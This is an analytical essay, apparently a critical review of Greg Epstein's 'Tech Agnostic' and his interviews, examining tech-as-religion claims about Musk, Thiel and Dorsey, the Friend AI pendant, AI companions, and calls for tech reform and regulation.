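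For support, Epstein turned to Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Virginia who studies privacy and online abuse. Citron told him she worried that gifted technologists can go astray because their screens hide "the people whom they hurt". She added that anyone who wants a society for "future cyborgs" seems to lack the flesh-and-blood relationships that Martin Buber described. Buber, a Jewish philosopher, argued in *I and Thou* (1923) that life gets its meaning from relationships in which we meet one another as full human beings, not as objects. Epstein, an atheist, accepts this view of human relationships but not Buber's belief that they also connect us to God.

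Citron's first point is good and doesn't depend on anyone's psychology. The owner of a platform with a billion users can't see most of the people it harms, however many friends he has. Her second point is weak because it infers people's private lives from their opinions about the far future. Someone with a loving family can still believe that minds could run on computers. Citron names nobody in the version of her remarks that Epstein printed in TIME, but when he repeated them to Hendrix, he identified the cyborg-builders as people like Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire convicted of fraud.

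To show that Musk is seen as a saviour, Epstein cites Jack Dorsey, who co-founded Twitter and supported its sale to Musk in 2022. Epstein told Hendrix that Dorsey had called Musk the "singular solution" he trusted "to take humanity to the stars". The notes to the introduction of Epstein's book show that these words come from two tweets by two people. Dorsey wrote that he trusted Musk's mission "to extend the light of consciousness". The part about the stars comes from a tweet Musk had posted a year earlier. The book keeps the tweets separate, but Epstein combined them in the interview and again in TIME.

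Epstein also left out what problem Dorsey thought Musk would solve. Fortune (2023) quotes Dorsey as writing that in principle nobody should own or run Twitter, and that Musk was the solution to "the problem of it being a company". That is mainly a view about who should own a website. But the line about consciousness is still a strange thing to write about a buyer, so Epstein had some reason to read it as religious.

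But Dorsey had changed his mind by April 2023, a year and a half before these interviews. Asked whether Musk had proved to be the right leader, he answered "No" and said "It all went south", according to CBS News' *Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey slams Elon Musk's management of the company*. Epstein didn't mention this. Dorsey had given up on his saviour within a year over how Musk handled the business, as people normally do with a disappointing chief executive.

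### What the election changed

In the book, Epstein notes that Trump pardoned Levandowski, the founder of the AI church, at the encouragement of Thiel and others. But he said little about leaders and elections in the week before the vote. On publication day, The Ink brought up Musk in its introduction, while Epstein's opening answers were about capitalism and Constantine. In Closer To Truth's *Five Questions with Greg Epstein* (2024), published on 1 November, he hoped that humanity would make progress in how people treat one another.

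Three days after the election, Epstein told Hendrix that he had been looking through his book for the place where he had predicted the result and "didn't quite find it". He told critics and reformers on the edges of the tech world to let themselves grieve for a while. In December he told the Super Data Science Podcast that he hadn't realised how much some of the ideas he was studying would influence the election. He thought Trump appealed to people largely because he seemed confident when they were frightened and uncertain. Epstein says much the same about preachers who claim that only they know the way.

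It is less clear that tech's theology had much to do with the result. Epstein cited the New York Times writer Tressie McMillan Cottom, who had compared online influencers and their followers to a secular religion. His examples were podcasters promoting traditional masculinity and women promoting life as a traditional wife, and neither has much to do with the singularity or longtermism.

Local politics is also an explanation for why some tech leaders moved right, and it doesn't depend on ideas of heaven or hell. In *Gilded Rage*, the journalist Jacob Silverman told the economist Paul Krugman that the turn began well before 2024. He noticed it around 2021 and 2022, when the investor David Sacks got involved in the campaign to recall San Francisco's reformist district attorney.

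### Musk and Reagan's preachers

Hendrix, who had read just before the interview that Musk had joined a call between Trump and the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, asked Epstein what he made of Musk. Epstein replied that Musk was taking on a "scaled-up" version of the role that megachurch preachers used to play for Republican politicians. He said Ronald Reagan had come to power with a newly active conservative coalition that included Jerry Falwell and Ralph Reed. Such preachers were still around, he said, but "mighty tech preachers and prophets" had joined and even overtaken them.

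Falwell is a fair example, since he founded the Moral Majority in 1979 and rallied evangelicals behind Reagan. But Reed was a political organiser, not a preacher. He was a student when Reagan won and made his name running the Christian Coalition after Reagan left office.

A bigger problem is that Falwell brought voters who already trusted him about how to live, while Musk brought money. Fortune (2024) reported from campaign filings that Musk, who had made only modest political donations before that election cycle, had given $118.6 million that year by mid-October to America PAC, a group he founded. The group paid for work to get Trump's voters to the polls. Gizmodo puts his total spending for Trump and other Republicans in 2024 at $290 million or more. These figures support Epstein's claim that Musk had unusual political power, though they don't show how many votes the money moved.

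Epstein told Hendrix about a lawsuit over women whom Musk had sent out to knock on doors. As he described it, they learned only after crossing state lines that they would have to knock on hundreds of doors for Trump, perhaps a thousand or more, before they got paid. Epstein said that Musk had tried to buy people's "activism". If so, Musk was short of followers who would knock on doors for free, while a preacher has plenty of them.

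The comparison works better for Twitter, now X, which Musk bought for $44 billion. Hendrix mentioned research that treats megachurches as media, a means of reaching many people and coordinating what they do. Musk has a whole platform for this, whereas Falwell had a television programme. Epstein took up the point about control, saying that a religion seeking mass worship wants people who will let others decide what matters.

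Musk looks even more like a donor after his second big election. *Musk Downplays Support of Republican Candidates After Record Election Spending* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reported that he spent nearly half a billion dollars supporting Republicans in the 2026 midterms and then announced "I'm not MAGA". During the campaign, The Week's *Musk* (2026) said that candidates "want his money but not him", whereas Reagan's allies wanted Falwell's blessing.

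### Messiahs in 2025

By the time of his MIT talk in March 2025, Epstein had gone from comparing tech leaders with preachers to comparing them with messiahs. In announcing the talk, the Knight Science Journalism Program at MIT named three men as background to its question about messianic figures.

It said that Musk had more than doubled his wealth since the book came out, to nearly half a trillion dollars. That was roughly true in December 2024, but by the day of the talk Tesla's share price had fallen by about half, erasing a large part of his fortune.

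It said that Thiel was promoting Christianity in Silicon Valley and had proclaimed Trump the herald of the "apokálypsis". Thiel had used the word in the Financial Times that January in its Greek sense of an unveiling, and he hoped the new government would release old secrets. He also talks in earnest about the end of the world, as Christensen discusses in *Antichrist or Armageddon?*. But his Antichrist comes from the Bible and he preaches Christianity, so he is awkward evidence that tech has replaced it.

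Bill Gates is the oddest choice. According to the announcement, he speculated that people would need a "new religion or a new philosophy" to cope with the changes AI will bring. He didn't offer one himself, and Epstein has been saying something similar about humanism for years.

In June 2025, after Musk and Trump had fallen out, Epstein told Strike Graph that Musk might be having a messianic moment. He compared Musk to Shabtai Tzvi, who convinced much of the Jewish world in the 1600s that he was the Messiah, then converted to Islam when the Ottoman sultan made him choose between conversion and death. Epstein said Musk had "essentially been banished". But as Gizmodo reported, Musk's break from political spending lasted two months, and he later went to China with Trump as a guest of honour.

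The forecast was wrong, but the story suggests a limit on tech leaders' power that Epstein didn't point out. Shabtai Tzvi had believers all over the world and still had to obey the sultan. Similarly, Musk was the richest man in the world, but his place in government depended on a president who could dismiss him and take him back. Musk's dependence on the president is hard to reconcile with the claim that tech is now more powerful than anything else.

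Other writers explain tech leaders' power without referring to the leaders' childhoods or theology. *Muskism*, a book discussed on a Carnegie Endowment podcast, argues that Musk has pioneered a form of capitalism that fuses technology with political power. Adrian Daub, a Stanford professor whose earlier work helped inspire Epstein's chapters on belief, writes in a newer book that tech companies have "stopped promising us the world and are instead content to dominate it" (quoted in Stanford's *New book takes on the dominance of Silicon Valley billionaires*).

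Epstein had noticed something similar at Facebook. He told Strike Graph that Zuckerberg's company once had to sound like a community organiser, and that it no longer tries to. If he and Daub are right, tech leaders are preaching less but still hold their power, and their money and market share are a better guide to that power than what they say.

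## The humanist alternative: agnosticism and reform

Epstein is an atheist by profession, but he rejects atheism about tech, even though his book compares AI to gods and hells. "I'm just an agnostic" in the world of tech, he told the Harvard Divinity School panel in February 2025. He explained that some people say they are building gods, and he can neither stop them nor prove them wrong.

Epstein can't prove that there is no God either, so this doesn't explain why he treats the two cases differently. He gave a better reason in Nautilus, where he wrote that he often can't tell whether a given technology will do people good. He thinks some technology surely deserves our faith, "in the secular sense", but it is hard to know which. He also told Hendrix that many of these technologies are a higher power than he is, though not necessarily a morally better one. No atheist would say that about God,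 but tech's products exist and some work, so Epstein is agnostic about how much good they will do and which of the prophecies will come true.

Epstein told Publishers Weekly that he used to think an agnostic was simply someone who can't make up their mind. He changed his view after meeting Lesley Hazleton, a journalist who wrote *Agnostic: A Spirited Manifesto*. She finds it joyful to say that you don't know and wonderful to recognise that not everything is knowable. In *The Weird Worship of Tech That Demands Serious Questioning*, an article for the Next Big Idea Club, Epstein quotes her phrase "a spirited delight in not knowing" and contrasts it with the false confidence of chatbots, such as the one from Google that suggested gluing cheese to pizza.

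Hazleton's defence of agnosticism works better for religion than for tech. If nobody can ever know whether God exists, we may as well enjoy the uncertainty. But researchers can find out whether a chatbot makes teenagers lonelier, and a parent waiting for the answer has little reason to enjoy not knowing. People also have to make decisions about tech before the answers come, while they can put off deciding about heaven for a lifetime. A school, for example, has to either allow phones in class or ban them.

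In the book's conclusion, Epstein argues for reclaiming the word "agnostic". His argument convinced Graeff, a scholar who studies technology as culture and who says in *Tech Agnostic book review* (2025) that he is now willing to call himself a tech agnostic. Graeff describes his mixed feelings as "a choice rather than a cop out", which he reached after living through several waves of optimism and pessimism.

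Epstein doesn't always stay agnostic. His Next Big Idea Club article concludes that technology belongs as a tool and "nothing more", which settles the question in advance. He told Closer To Truth that he wants people to start out sceptical both that AI is the solution to every problem and that it is our biggest threat. This is a sensible way to treat a sales pitch, because the seller should supply the evidence and someone who wrongly doubts it only misses a benefit for a while. It is riskier with a warning, because someone who wrongly doubts it may be unable to correct the mistake.

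### Four questions for a tech claim

Epstein doesn't give his interviewers a checklist for judging tech's claims, but he keeps asking the same kinds of things about them. This list is a reconstruction from his interviews, and the wording isn't his:

- Does the seller offer it as a tool or as salvation?
- Can anyone check the claim soon?
- Who gains if people believe it?
- Which human need does it push aside?

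The question about salvation reflects his complaint about tools sold as *the* solution, and the one about checking reflects his joke that Kurzweil's singularity never arrives next month. At Harvard Divinity School he said he would ask the god-builders "what's in it for you". In 2026 he described an ancient version of that question on How to Humanist, a podcast whose host works for the American Humanist Association. He said that thousands of years ago in India, sceptics such as the Lokayatas asked why such powerful gods needed their goats, and why priests who shared the gods' power needed the goats too. Much of what he says about Musk stems from the question about human needs.

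Only the question about checking bears directly on whether a claim is true, while the others help a reader decide how suspicious to be. Even the checking question can mislead, because some true claims take decades to confirm. Warnings in the 1980s about climate change would have done badly on it, and Epstein takes climate change very seriously.

### The Friend pendant

The questions are most useful when applied to a particular product. Avi Schiffmann, who dropped out of Harvard, founded the company behind Friend, a listening AI pendant. In Nautilus, Epstein quotes Schiffmann comparing it to the relationship people used to have with God. On the Center for Humane Technology's programme, Epstein said that Schiffmann calls the pendant "a replacement for God". In a clip played on the programme, Schiffmann made the milder claim that talking to such an AI was "like God in a way", because it is always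 present and listens without judgement.

Schiffmann's claim is large, but he is selling companionship rather than salvation, and his claim is much easier to test than Kurzweil's. Researchers could give the pendant to half of a group of lonely volunteers, then ask everyone three months later how lonely they felt and how often they had seen their friends. Epstein doesn't suggest such a test in either place, and he cites no evidence about how the pendant affects its wearers.

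Schiffmann's company gains from each sale and the wearer may too, but the people nearby probably don't. Epstein says the pendant "surveils everything you say and hear", which includes the words of people who never agreed to wear one.

It is harder to say what the pendant displaces. Laine Perfas (2026) brought Epstein together with two researchers for *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, a Harvard podcast about AI companions. She cited a study that found that more than a quarter of US adults, including nearly 40% of those under 50, turn to chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes. One of the researchers, the psychologist Anat Perry, said that a chatbot always takes your side, but sometimes you need a friend to tell you to get out of bed or to apologise. She said that we don't enjoy this friction but we grow through it.

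A companion can only displace friends that someone already has, though. As Laine Perfas pointed out, many people are struggling with their mental health, and there aren't enough professionals to treat them. A pendant may be better than nothing for a person with nobody to talk to, or it may make it easier for them to stay isolated. Raskin reminded Epstein of Sewell Setzer, a teenager who fell in love with another company's AI companion and took his own life. We can't judge from one death how companions affect most users, but it is a good reason to test them before selling them to teenagers.

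Epstein doesn't object to imagined companionship in itself. He told How to Humanist that while writing *Tech Agnostic* he found himself having conversations with his father, who had died when Epstein was 18. He pictured a version of his father who would be proud of him. Epstein knew that he was supplying his father's side of the conversation, and no company was listening in. When the host said she took comfort in thinking that her dead mother was still guiding her, he didn't try to talk her out of it, but he said we should be "skeptical even of our own longing".

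### Who the reformers are

When Epstein calls for a tech reformation, he is thinking of modern religious reformers. In Nautilus he names Martin Luther King Jr., for his influence on American Christianity, and Rabbis for Human Rights, whose members come from across the Jewish spectrum and work to protect Palestinian rights. He also names his friend Lama Rod Owens, who was ordained in the Tibetan Buddhist tradition and wants to make Buddhism more radically inclusive. All of them are honest about what their communities have done wrong, and they stay to improve those communities instead of leaving and dismissing everyone else as deluded.

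Reform is a slightly surprising choice for a humanist. On How to Humanist, Epstein explained that as the modern world emerged, some people challenged religion from within while others, including those who became humanists, left it. He is outside religion himself, but he asks tech's critics to stay within tech, probably because hardly anyone can leave it.

Religious reformers can also appeal to a scripture their audience already accepts, which tech's reformers can't. King could quote the Hebrew prophets to Christians, and Epstein himself says that justice is a key theme of the Hebrew Bible. Tech's hockey-stick graph offers no moral standard that reformers could hold investors to. The nearest equivalent to scripture in tech is a company's mission statement, which the company can rewrite whenever it likes, as Facebook did in 2017.

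The tech reformer Epstein describes most fully in Nautilus is Payton Croskey, who studied African American studies and computer science at Princeton. As an undergraduate, she called for an "augmented undercommons", a parallel place for people who refuse to live under technology's "watchful eye". Epstein doesn't think she is trying to build it. He admires the idea as an alternative to Silicon Valley, which he considers largely mythical too, and it encouraged him when he felt most hopeless. But it is hard to see how a programmer or a voter should act on the idea.

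Epstein says Croskey's idea reminds him of Bluesky, a social network where he felt people could talk without billionaires manipulating them. Bluesky began as a project inside Twitter under Dorsey, so it is a better example of reform from within than of Croskey's parallel place. It is also a venture-funded business, and many of its users joined because they had given up on Twitter.

Epstein told Hendrix about others who had shared painful experiences with him, including Gilliard, his guide in Detroit; Veena Dubal, a law professor who studies gig work; and Kate O'Neill, a writer known as the Tech Humanist. He hoped readers would feel that they could push through as these people had. Most of the people he found wisest were women, people of colour or both, and he thinks people whom tech has marginalised may find it easier to imagine how to fight back. Dubal's subject shows that some of this fight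 has to be over the law, since gig workers' rights depend on whether it treats them as employees.

In the manifesto at the end of the book, which Hendrix quoted, Epstein tells readers to honour "the apostates, heretics and Cassandras among us". Cassandra was the Trojan prophet whose true warnings nobody believed. Epstein calls Hinton a doomer, although Hinton's warnings about AI would seem to make him one of these Cassandras.

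### Relationships first, and slower

Epstein's priority is how people treat one another. He told Closer To Truth that he also wants healthy technological progress, but would feel much more confident about the future if we emphasised our behaviour more. He told Publishers Weekly that he would like Silicon Valley's emerging leaders to talk with people who sincerely preach that God is love. He prefers that message to a gospel of optimisation in which, as he puts it in Nautilus, inefficiency is a sin.

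Jen Louis, who had led integrity and policy teams at Facebook and Google, gave a concrete example on the Harvard panel. She said that in tech she would ask whether working on a problem offered a high return on investment, but at divinity school she met people who had worked on poverty for 30 years without solving it and still turned up. She also said that tech culture leaves little room for admitting mistakes, and that reform would mean treating humility as a virtue. That advice is useful for an industry that releases products to a billion people, because someone has to be willing to say when a product isn't working.

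Humility is also the best argument for going slower, which Epstein wants in most cases. If we can't tell which technologies will do good, it is worth taking time to find out, especially when mistakes are hard to undo. But delay can also cause deaths, as Raskin's "invisible graveyard" suggests. Epstein would therefore have to say which technologies should wait, since the case for hurrying is stronger for a cancer drug than for a talking pendant.

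### Does tech need preachers or prosecutors?

In *Book Review*, for the online magazine The Arts Fuse, the journalist Preston Gralla accepts Epstein's diagnosis but calls his solutions "bland, vague, and toothless". Gralla writes that Epstein wants to flatten tech's hierarchies but doesn't say how, and that he urges readers to "Be a human in a tech-first world." This reminds Gralla of Catholics in the 1960s who thought playing guitars at mass could help reform the Church, but the guitars didn't stop priests from raping children or the Church from covering it up. He concludes that tech is a "hard-nosed business", not a religion, and that only strict regulation and determined prosecutors can rein it in.

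Gralla is right that tech needs the law, but he can argue this without denying that tech is a religion. The Catholic Church is clearly a religious institution, and it took journalists, lawsuits and grand juries to reveal the scale of the abuse within it. King's career also supports Gralla's remedy. He preached, but he also campaigned for the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act, which bound people whose views hadn't changed.

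Epstein agrees with Gralla more than the review suggests. Near the end of his interview with Hendrix, he said there need to be "real guardrails in place, real regulations", and a real breaking up of the biggest powers. He expected a struggle, which fits his favourite quotation, a line from the Mishnah (an ancient rabbinic text) that you needn't finish the work but may not give it up. But he gave these demands only a sentence. Neither Hendrix, in summarising the book's manifesto, nor Gralla, in describing its remedies, mentions regulation, so evidently neither took it for the book's main demand.

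Epstein didn't tell Hendrix which companies to break up, what the regulations should require or who should enforce them. Those details matter because his demands can conflict. Governments usually break up companies to increase competition, but Marks, the Anthropic researcher, said competition kept people building AI even when it alarmed them. Five smaller AI companies might well move faster than one big one. Having both smaller companies and slower AI requires a rule that binds every company, such as compulsory safety tests before release.

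Graeff, who had followed tech critically for years, complains instead that he learned nothing new about its ethical pitfalls and that Epstein could have made the main argument in an essay. But he found the comparison with religion useful because it takes belief seriously. He writes that people with irrational views of tech hold complex values that outlive whoever first promoted them, so they aren't only the victims of hucksters. This is a good reply to Gralla, because a prosecutor can punish a company for what it did but can't change what its engineers think is worth building.

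### The dialogues and the fellowship

Since the book, Epstein's work has focused more on belief than on law. In autumn 2025 he began a series of dialogues with religious, spiritual and ethical leaders about the role of tech in our lives. According to the Berkman Klein Center, the project starts from the assumption that people can make useful tech "without creating an object of worship". Ross wrote beforehand that it would include humanist leaders and even tech leaders. The project is funded by the Omidyar Network, a foundation supported by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Epstein's question about who gains applies here too, although he was making the same criticisms of tech before the project began.

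AI companies have also been holding similar conversations. *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026), in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reported that representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI met Hindu, Sikh, Baha'i, Greek Orthodox and Mormon groups, among others, in New York that spring. The organisers hope eventually to agree on principles that the companies will follow. Rumman Chowdhury, who served as US science envoy for AI under President Biden, called such efforts a distraction at best. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected that these discussions assume companies will build the systems and are limited to how to make the result good.

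Epstein's dialogues are separate from that meeting, and their premise leaves him free to ask whether a system should be built at all. But Chowdhury's objection will also apply to them if they produce only more conversation. The Berkman Klein Center's description of the project reports no results.

Epstein is also a 2026–27 fellow at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, which studies media, politics and public policy. The center's *Introducing the 2026-27 class of Shorenstein Fellows* describes his plan to look for ways that scholars, journalists and people in popular culture could work together to get the public thinking critically about AI and different faiths talking about it. It doesn't mention regulation. He is also co-writing a series of humanist graphic novels, which he discussed on How to Humanist. He said little about tech there, except that we often affirm "the creations of humanity" more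 than human beings themselves.
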